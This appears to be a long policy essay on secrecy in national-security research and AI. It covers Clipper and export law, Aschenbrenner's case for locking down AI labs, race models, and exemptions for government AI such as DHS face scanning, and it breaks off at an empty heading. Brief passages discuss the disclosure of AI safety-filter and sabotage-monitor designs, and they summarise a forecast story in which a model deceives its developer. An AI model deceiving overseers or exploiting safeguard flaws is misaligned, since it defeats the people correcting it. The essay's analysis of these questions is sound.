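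*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a March briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, calls NSDD-189 "still-current" and explains that export rules on technology with both civilian and military uses follow the same idea. A university group that invents a training method and intends to publish it can generally work with foreign students and colleagues without an export license. The group may lose this protection if it accepts secrecy terms, for example by signing a nondisclosure agreement to study a company's unreleased model. The directive does not protect research that AI companies fund themselves, which includes most work on frontier models.

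The rules on whom American scientists may work with have changed. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon funding to universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions, and the 2026 act extends the restrictions, according to a summary by AAU, an association of research universities. Congress considered but did not pass a requirement that universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they leave their jobs. The restrictions are not specific to AI, and they leave scientists free to publish. Since a Chinese laboratory can read a published paper, the restrictions do little to keep its contents secret. They make more sense as a way to stop the transfer of unpublished know-how, which is harder for rivals to get than published papers, as it was in 1985.

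### The Clipper chip

Cryptographers have a technical reason to want openness, in addition to the usual scientific one. Since the nineteenth century they have followed a rule, named after the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An enemy will eventually capture a machine or bribe an engineer, and changing a stolen key takes moments compared with replacing every device that uses the cipher. Designers usually cannot prove that a cipher is secure, so the best evidence is that many skilled people have tried to break it and failed, but a secret design is tested only by people its owner employs.

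The government gave outsiders a chance to test one of its own designs when it announced the Clipper chip in 1993. Clipper encrypted telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack, but it also let the police listen in. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA drew up the plans in a hurry after learning that AT&T was about to sell an encrypted telephone device without such access.

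At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held three things:

| Contents | Length |
|---|---|
| The chip's serial number | 32 bits |
| The key for this call, encrypted with the chip's own key | 80 bits |
| A checksum, to detect tampering | 16 bits |

The chip encrypted the whole block again with a key common to all the devices. Two agencies each held half of every chip's own key. Police with authority to tap a call could read the serial number, get both halves, and recover the key for the call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip was designed not to decrypt anything until it had a valid one.

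Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip could check only a block's 16-bit checksum. It had no record of the other chip, so it could not check the serial number or the encrypted key. A caller could therefore feed random blocks to their own chip until one passed, which took about 65,536 tries, and then send that block. The other phone would accept it, and the police would recover nothing useful. Blaze found this without knowing how Skipjack worked or how the chip computed the checksum.

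NIST (1994) replied that Clipper still met its "basic design objective" of secure communications with lawful wiretaps. NIST was right about the security, since Blaze had not broken Skipjack and callers' privacy was intact. But the wiretaps were the reason for the project, and anyone with modest skill could now evade them. The NSA deserves some credit, because it had given Blaze the test hardware and agreed to let him publish. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway. It required expensive chips when software could encrypt for almost nothing, and its database of keys would have been a tempting target for thieves.

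### Bernstein and the export rules

The government also used export rules to encourage companies to adopt Clipper. It treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it, but they could export products with Clipper freely. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, ran into the same rules when he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms license for the program, for the academic paper about it, and for a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and the department later withdrew its claim over the paper.

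A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed, two to one, that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) objected that officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", which was too vague to limit them much. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The rules also let people export a program printed in a book but not the same program on a floppy disk.

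The Bernstein case left little binding law, although critics often treat it as a victory for free speech. The appeals court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A government that wanted to license the publication of AI code would not have to overturn a precedent, though it would have to answer Fletcher's objections.

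The Clinton administration had commercial reasons to loosen export rules on encryption. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, explains that the administration judged secure communications and a strong American software industry to be worth some loss of intelligence. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes that the NSA itself came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s.

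### What the NSA feared and what it lost

The NSA's fears were reasonable. Foreign governments could adopt ciphers that it could not break, or learn from published research that their existing ones were weak. A published advance could also make American codes less secure and shorten the life of equipment that would take years to replace. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030.

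Most people in a position to know say the damage was small. Inman later said that foreigners adopted encryption much more slowly than he had expected. Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA during the Clipper dispute, recalled in the NZ Herald that the agency had publicly warned it was "going deaf". "We lost," he said, adding that the NSA's signals intelligence had since been better than at any time in history. Police wiretaps also remained effective. By Blaze's count, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence.

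None of these former officials offered figures from the NSA, and McConnell had since joined the boards of cybersecurity companies. Keith Alexander, another former director, still wanted investigators with a warrant to have access, and warned that terrorists could otherwise plan in secret. The export rules may also have slowed the spread of encryption, since Blaze says they discouraged companies from building it into their products. If so, the NSA lost little partly because the rules delayed the effects of publication for twenty years.

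Engineers laid the foundations of the web while strong encryption was hard to export, and Blaze thinks the web is still less secure as a result. Inman came to agree with Hellman that weak commercial security itself threatened the country. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He pointed to the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter.

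### Ciphers and unpatched flaws in AI

Safeguard designs are the AI information most like a cipher. Safeguards include filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon and systems that monitor an AI agent for signs of sabotage. Many strangers can probe a public model, so its developer cannot rely on a secret design to protect it. If outsiders find a flaw in a filter, the developer can usually change it. Clipper's weak checksum was a flaw in this kind of safeguard.

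The comparison is imperfect because good ciphers survive public attack, and most AI safeguards so far do not. If a developer publishes the exact design of a filter, attackers may learn a trick that works on many models before anyone has a better filter. For now, the case for giving the design to many independent testers, with permission to publish after a delay, is stronger than the case for posting it online immediately. The NSA gave Blaze roughly that arrangement, and he sent the agency his paper before submitting it to a conference.

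A list of unpatched holes in a water utility's software is different, because publishing it mainly helps attackers until someone fixes the holes. The sensible course is to tell the manufacturer privately and publish later. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are worse still, because human bodies can't be patched like software, so there may never be a safe time to publish them.

Model weights resemble a cryptographic key in that they must be kept secret, but a company cannot make a stolen copy useless by changing its own. Test questions also resemble a key, and testers can replace them. A government could therefore publish how it tests models and what score counts as dangerous, while keeping the current questions secret.

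New training methods fit neither description. They are more like the discovery Diffie and Hellman published, which gave a new ability to everyone, including the NSA's targets. Public attempts to break such a method do not make it safer. The case for publishing it rests on the Corson panel's argument that secrecy may slow a country's own researchers more than it slows rivals.

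## Proposals for secret national AI projects

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), makes the most detailed case for keeping training methods secret. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, by about 2027. AGI could then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial stake in some of his forecasts.

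In "Lock Down the Labs", the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that training methods need protection years sooner than model weights do, because better algorithms can replace computing power. Stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, but a good method improves every later model.

Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the AI labs' methods. Thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks. According to prosecutors, one Google engineer took AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes and saving the notes as PDFs. Aschenbrenner thought better security could work because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

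Many in Washington now share this worry. Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that witnesses at a June House hearing described decades of Chinese technology theft, though others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Yusuf Mahmood had told the same committee in April to expect the theft to escalate, with growing support from China's security services. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. But distillation, one way of extracting them, requires only a model's outputs, so keeping training methods secret would not stop it.

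In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, but he also wants a lead large enough to leave time for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to check whether a new system was under control and still be ahead, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead. With only a two-month lead, it would fall behind if it paused that long. He proposes that once it was clear the United States would win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

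### What a two-year lead is worth

Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so that each year's methods need roughly a third of the computing power that the previous year's needed for the same result. If a country's methods are t years ahead of its rival's, the advantage is equivalent to multiplying its computing power by

10^(0.5t)

| Lead in methods | Equivalent increase in computing power |
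|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times |

For comparison, he guessed that US chip export controls had made computing power about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. By that measure, a one-year lead in secrets is worth about as much as the chip controls.

Leaks shrink the advantage quickly because the gains from each method multiply. If a tenfold advantage comes from four methods, each worth a factor of about 1.8, one leak reduces the advantage to 5.6, a second to 3.2 and a third to 1.8.

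Independent rediscovery has the same effect as theft. If Chinese researchers find each method six months after the Americans do, the American lead stays at six months, or a factor of 1.8, no matter how many secrets the Americans accumulate. Keeping a two-year lead would require secrets that last two years.

Some secrets have lasted much less time than that. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining its training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its method. A four-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.5. The true gap was longer, because OpenAI had worked on o1 for some time before releasing it, and other methods may be harder to guess.

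Security also slows down the people who have the secrets. Aschenbrenner would accept a 10 percent slowdown. He argues that it is better to keep 90 percent of American progress as a national edge than to lose all of it to theft. This comparison leaves out what China would discover for itself. Suppose the two countries start level, secrecy stops every leak, and Chinese researchers progress half as fast as Americans would without the security rules. After two years, a 10 percent slowdown leaves the Americans ahead by a factor of 2.5. With a 40 percent slowdown, their lead shrinks to a factor of 1.3, and at 50 percent they have none. Nobody knows what the real slowdown would be, but the measures Aschenbrenner wants are far stricter than anything AI researchers are used to.

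A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI took over AI research. Aschenbrenner thinks that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, into one year. At that rate, a two-month lead would amount to a factor of almost 7 in algorithmic progress, and a six-month lead to a factor of more than 300. This possibility is now at the center of the debate over US technology controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026. Automating research would make secrets more valuable, but they may not last as long, since a rival with its own automated researchers could rediscover methods faster.

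Some doubt that China could use stolen methods without the practical experience behind them. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese labs already know how to train large models, and that somebody could explain the important ideas in a one-hour call. If he is right, those ideas are also very hard to keep secret. His historical evidence is weaker. He says that withholding Fermi's graphite measurement doomed the German bomb project, but Germany also lacked the pure coke it would have needed.

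### From company security to a government project

Aschenbrenner doubts that companies could protect AGI by themselves. He cites a security expert's estimate that even after a private company's crash effort to improve security, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Adequate protection would mean cutting data centers off from outside networks and guarding them like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring, and would have less freedom to leave their jobs.

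In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. The government would not have to nationalize the companies, which could merge more or less voluntarily or work for the Pentagon as Boeing does. He presents the project mainly as a prediction, but also calls it the only sane option.

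Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its first recommendation. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, recommends that Congress fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and give their supplies the highest priority rating in the defense procurement system. The recommendation mentions neither secrecy nor safety. Leaving out safety is a serious gap if the purpose of a lead is to allow time for safety work, because a lead allows that time only if the country holding it intends to slow down.

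The commission has since published evidence that complicates the case for secrecy. *Two Loops* (March 2026) describes how open methods let Chinese companies innovate close to the frontier with limited computing power. If those companies learn a great deal from one another's publications, American secrecy cuts off only one of their sources. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) counts openness among America's advantages.

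Other groups have worked on the details or proposed something milder. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the firm Gladstone AI, examines how the government could build and secure such a project, and how it could fail. It draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and wrote that America's task is largely to avoid "squandering our advantage". In the better scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a summary on MEXC. That lead comes from tighter export controls, action against distillation and exports of American AI infrastructure. None of these policies requires a secret government project, and some would also help Anthropic's business.

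By May 2026 the project had not materialized. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that most of the essay's technical forecasts had come true or were on track, but most of its political prescriptions had not been carried out. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened its export controls.

### How China might respond

A rival that believes it is about to lose permanently may act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. They object to using a lead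 to dominate another great power, but not to secrecy as such, because they also want to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and rogue states.

Secrecy may protect a project from saboteurs who cannot find it, although a data center that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Secrecy can also frighten rival governments. If hundreds of leading researchers disappeared into a secure facility, Chinese officials could not tell whether the Americans were six months or six years from superintelligence, or whether they planned to pause for safety, and might well assume the worst. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov correctly inferred from missing physics articles that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, but another government could misinterpret similar evidence.

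*Please Don't Win the AI Race* compares superintelligence to a shield that could stop every nuclear missile. The Soviet Union could tolerate falling behind the United States as long as its own missiles still deterred an attack, but it would have had to act before the Americans finished a perfect shield. Aschenbrenner also sees a danger of attack, writing that states will have a big incentive to disable one another's data centers. He hopes that a clear American lead would persuade China to negotiate. An established lead might do so, but China would see the United States building it and would have the most reason to attack before it became decisive.

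*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also give reasons against it. The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). But if superintelligence is that powerful, rivals have good reason to go to war over it, losing control of it would be a catastrophe, and the people who control it could end democracy at home. Someone who doubts that it would be that powerful can avoid these conclusions, but also has much less reason to race.

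Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two countries face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other was holding back too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. The danger in a trust dilemma comes largely from uncertainty, which a secret project increases. Aschenbrenner considers an agreement unrealistic because, if a few months' lead is decisive, a country could break the agreement in secret and win before anyone reacted. His objection is strongest if cheating is hard to detect, so much of the disagreement is about whether inspectors could verify what happens in a large data center without learning how to copy the work.

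IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends developing security guidelines for model weights and testing them in a government facility. It also recommends that the United States and China write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. Together, these measures would protect the weights without hiding the existence or general progress of the AI work.

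Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), questions whether China is racing toward superintelligence in the way American advocates claim. He finds the public evidence thin and warns that talk of a race may help to start one. This does not refute Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership probably had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and worried about what would happen when it did. But if China is not yet racing, starting a secret American project now gives up a chance for an agreement and supplies Chinese advocates of a race with their best argument.

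Security might encourage a race even if no competitor misreads another. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* points out that if anyone could steal a model as soon as it was trained, developers would gain little by paying to train one. Better security makes winning worthwhile again. The point is fair in the extreme case, but AI companies kept spending heavily on training while their security was weak, so the threat of theft has not discouraged them much.

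### Who decides inside a secret project

Aschenbrenner also wants a government project because he does not trust company executives with superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that governments have constitutions, courts and generals who may refuse illegal orders, and that these have checked power for centuries. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise compares the heads of AI companies to a president who can launch nuclear weapons alone. People with no interest in secrecy share this worry. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take control of AI away from "oligarchs".

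But most of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on work only if the people applying them have enough information. Voters cannot punish a decision they do not know about, and a judge who relies on the government's own declaration can rarely tell whether it is complete. Officials also decide who receives a clearance, so they can exclude outside critics, and inside critics depend on the people they criticize to keep their jobs. An employee who takes a safety warning to a newspaper may go to prison.

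Secret AI projects could pose a danger that earlier secret projects did not. A government that wanted to abuse its power has always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, and some of them could refuse or expose the abuse. If AI systems can do that work, a small group may no longer need their cooperation. The same group would control the systems and decide who could know what the systems were doing.

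In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively argue against merging the Western labs into a single project. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China. A single project might have better security, but it would be a more attractive target, and the government could help several projects improve their security without merging them. They consider concentrated power the biggest problem, since several developers can compete for customers, expose one another's failures and prevent any one group from monopolizing the most capable AI.

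In *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine how such decisions might be made. China steals an advanced model from a leading American company and is soon only months behind. The company then finds evidence that its newest system is deceiving it, and the public learns of this only when a whistleblower leaks a memo. A small committee of executives and officials must choose whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each choice. It is fiction, and its plot also supports Aschenbrenner's warning about theft, since the stolen model is the reason a pause could lose the American lead. But it illustrates how few people would decide whether to use that lead for safety work, and how little anyone else could do about it.

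Some of these problems can be fixed from inside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes regular reports, formal ways to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It would also let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause, and would set risk thresholds beyond which work must stop. Cleared people could do all of this in secret, much as Feynman did at Oak Ridge. But these measures would be hard to enforce if the same officials run the project, choose the thresholds and control the clearances. In that case, someone outside their chain of command needs to see the reports and have the power to act on them.

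Secrecy can also slow safety research enough to offset the extra time it is meant to provide. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, security strong enough to stop a hostile state would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. If it halved researchers' output, a year's lead would allow only six months' worth of ordinary safety work. Outside researchers who now find flaws in released models would contribute nothing. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a stolen model leaves no time for safety research at any speed, which is true if the alternative to such security really is immediate theft.

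### What the race models assume

Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to study when competitors neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety effort is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

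Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds losing to the other. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins as long as there is no disaster, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety effort of 0.5. They choose this level because a small cut in safety would improve a team's chance of winning by just enough to offset the greater chance of disaster. The risk of disaster is therefore 50 percent.

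Now suppose both teams learn that team A's capability is 0.6 and team B's is 0.5. If A chose a safety effort of 0.2, its score would be 0.4, and B could win by choosing 0.05. B has not done anything reckless, but A knows that it could, so to be sure of winning, A has to cut its safety effort to 0.1, which B cannot beat even with no safety effort. This raises the risk to 90 percent.

In general, the leader can choose a safety effort as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. If A's capability were 0.9 and B's 0.1, A could choose 0.8, and the risk would be only 20 percent. Knowing a rival's position therefore raises the risk when the race is close but lowers it when one team is far ahead. Close races are common enough in this example that this knowledge raises the average risk from 50 to 67 percent.

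Armstrong and colleagues sum up their finding as more information meaning more danger. Working through the equations for two levels of enmity shows that this is not quite right in every case:

| What the teams know | Average risk, enmity 1 | Average risk, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% at best |

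Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but no real laboratory is ignorant of its own abilities, so the practical choice is between the last two rows. At the lower level of enmity, publishing both teams' positions can reduce the risk, because a team that doesn't hate its rival would rather let a reasonably careful leader win than take a much bigger risk to overtake it.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also find that information can raise or lower the risk, and that much depends on how decisive a small lead is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by cutting safety slightly. If a lead only improves the odds of winning, the same cut gains less, so learning that a rival is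 close is less dangerous.

The number of teams also matters. With an enmity of 1 and no information, five teams would each choose a safety effort of only 0.2, so the risk would be 80 percent. This favors merging the American labs. But the model holds enmity fixed, and Hadshar and Davidson worry that a merger would increase hostility between the two remaining projects, one American and one Chinese.

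Both sides of the secrecy debate can cite the models because the models deal with knowledge of who is ahead, while Aschenbrenner mainly wants to hide how to get ahead. If methods stay secret, the leader's margin grows, and in the model a larger margin makes the winner safer. That result assumes that the leader knows how large its lead is and uses it to improve safety, that the rival cannot steal or sabotage anything, and that the leader's own researchers work as well in secret as in the open. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the assumption about sabotage, and the harm secrecy does to safety research undermines the assumption about working in secret.

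In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that publishing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could tighten the final stage of a race to develop advanced AI, until no developer could adopt a safety measure that caused delay without falling behind. But he favored openness about safety measures and about what developers intend to do with advanced AI. A government could follow this advice by keeping its training methods secret and publishing its safety research and its plans. Some techniques would be hard to classify, though. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI safer, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

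## National security exemptions from fairness and disclosure rules

Governments also use AI on people, and secrecy can hide whether it treats them equally. The United States and the European Union both require officials to assess risky AI and record where they use it, but these rules largely exempt national security uses.

In the United States, these exemptions depend on the legal definition of a national security system. A system qualifies if it serves intelligence work, military command, codebreaking or weapons, but payroll and other routine office software does not. A system also qualifies if it always runs under the procedures for protecting classified information. Classifying a system can therefore exempt it from the ordinary rules on testing and appeals, as well as keep it secret.

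### The 2024 rules for national security systems

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued separate rules for AI in national security systems. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* directed agencies to adopt AI faster while protecting civil rights, privacy and safety. Its companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the details.

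The framework first banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometrics (bodily data such as face scans or fingerprints) alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. It also required a human to stay involved in any presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the bans were weaker than they looked. One barred agencies from "unlawfully" disadvantaging people because of their race or sex, which was already illegal, and the word "solely" meant that the tracking ban did not apply if an agency could name a second reason.

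A larger group of uses counted as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger rights, safety or security. Uses presumed to be high-impact included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for police or military action, and labeling someone a suspected terrorist. Before using such a system, an agency had to weigh its benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions and check whether its accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it.

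An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following them would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security or interfere with critical operations. The officer had to tell the president's national security adviser within three days. The adviser also received each agency's yearly inventory of high-impact uses. The public would get each agency's total number of waivers, but not a description of what the systems they covered did. It would also get any categories of use that the agency had added to the lists, and as much of a yearly oversight report as secrecy allowed.

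The framework gave federal employees more protection than anyone else. If AI contributed to a decision to fire an intelligence analyst, the agency had to tell the analyst and, where practicable, offer a human review. The framework required neither for a traveler whom AI had helped label a terrorist. A reason for the difference is that notifying a spy would reveal that the government was watching, but innocent travelers also went without notice.

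### M-25-21 and the public inventories

Most other federal AI falls under memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), as the memorandum is titled, requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. For high-impact uses, they must also test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the system.

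M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from its risk practices and inventory requirement when they use AI in other systems. The Defense Department must follow the risk practices for AI in its other systems but does not have to inventory that AI.

| | 2024 framework, for national security systems (rescinded) | M-25-21, for other federal AI (in force) |
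|---|---|---|
| Inventory | High-impact uses, sent to the national security adviser | AI uses generally, with a public version |
| Waivers | Public total once a year | Public summary of each waiver and its justification |
| Accuracy across groups | Agencies had to look for significant differences | No explicit duty to compare groups |
| Human review of a decision | For federal personnel | For anyone affected, "when appropriate" |

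The row on accuracy shows, surprisingly, that the instruction to measure who gets the wrong answers was clearer in the rules for secret systems than it is in M-25-21. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for the risk of unlawful discrimination and to describe what their data contain about legally protected groups.

That instruction is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. Officials had 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The new policy should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate" and may restore much of what agencies lost in June, but NSPM-11 does not require officials to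 publish the new policy.

Until people can read that policy, the only public rules for these systems are general principles. Agencies may not use AI to conduct unlawful surveillance, censor speech or embed ideological bias, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing tells agencies how to meet these principles. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens have constitutional rights too. The same paragraph of NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect the Constitution, so noncitizens still have some protection, but the phrase could affect how agencies treat them where the Constitution's requirements are unclear.

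### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption on paper. Article 2(3) exempts AI supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, a system that also has a civilian or policing use stays covered. If a spy agency lends its face recognition software to the border police, the border police must follow the Act. But the exemption extends to private contractors, and each member state largely decides what its national security requires. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020, in a case about phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so that discretion has some limits.

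The Act requires less public disclosure than US policy does. Police, migration and border agencies will have to register their high-risk systems in a section of an EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Americans can look up the face recognition app that their immigration agents carry, but the German public will not be able to look up an equivalent app in the EU database.

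The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it. Article 3 excludes national defense entirely and lets a country exempt any AI activity "related to" protecting its national security interests. This is much wider than exempting activities "exclusively" for national security, since much border and police work relates to national security. Exempted activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions, but this condition adds little because countries already have to meet their human rights obligations.

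### A face scan by an immigration agent

Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration agents use to identify people, is outside the exemption. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists it under M-25-21, so the public should be able to see a good deal about it.

Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agents use a phone app to photograph people's faces or fingerprints. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which searches for a match using software from the Japanese company NEC. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents had used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. According to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that works with immigrants, the results can include an immigration judge's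 decisions, a deportation order and information about family members.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the facial recognition app on May 20, 2025. The public found out on June 26, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) reports that one email told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. DHS added the app to its public inventory in January 2026.

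At that point DHS listed 205 active uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS classed 51 of them as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. The other 46 belonged to categories that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, but DHS had decided they were not. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 30 uses involving face recognition.

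Mobile Fortify was among the 51. According to its entry, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring the app, and had no fail-safe to reduce the risk of serious harm and no appeal process. DHS AI Explorer, an outside website that reproduces the inventory, shows that ICE had not finished testing either, and that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models because they belong to CBP. Meanwhile, agents were using the app in an operation in Minnesota. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites the city of Minneapolis's estimate that the operation led to about 4,000 arrests.

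DHS filled in most of the missing information on its high-impact uses in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) examined the update, which lists more than 50 such uses but has less information on some systems than the January version. CBP reclassified an identity app for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about the risks. ICE moved its license plate tracking tool back to the pilot stage, where most of the requirements do not apply, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also retired the "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants since 2019 from one to five on how likely they were to abscond.

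DHS can shrink the high-impact list because the definition depends on whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision. One of the 46 uses it excluded is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts information from warrants and criminal records to help officers find people. DHS argues that the tool only produces addresses and that officers decide what to do with them. This is a reasonable reading of the definition, but a wrong address can send armed officers to the wrong home. DHS was already downgrading tools before M-25-21. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* describes how DHS first classed 33 percent of its 2024 uses as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended with about 20 percent.

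### What a wrongly flagged person can find out

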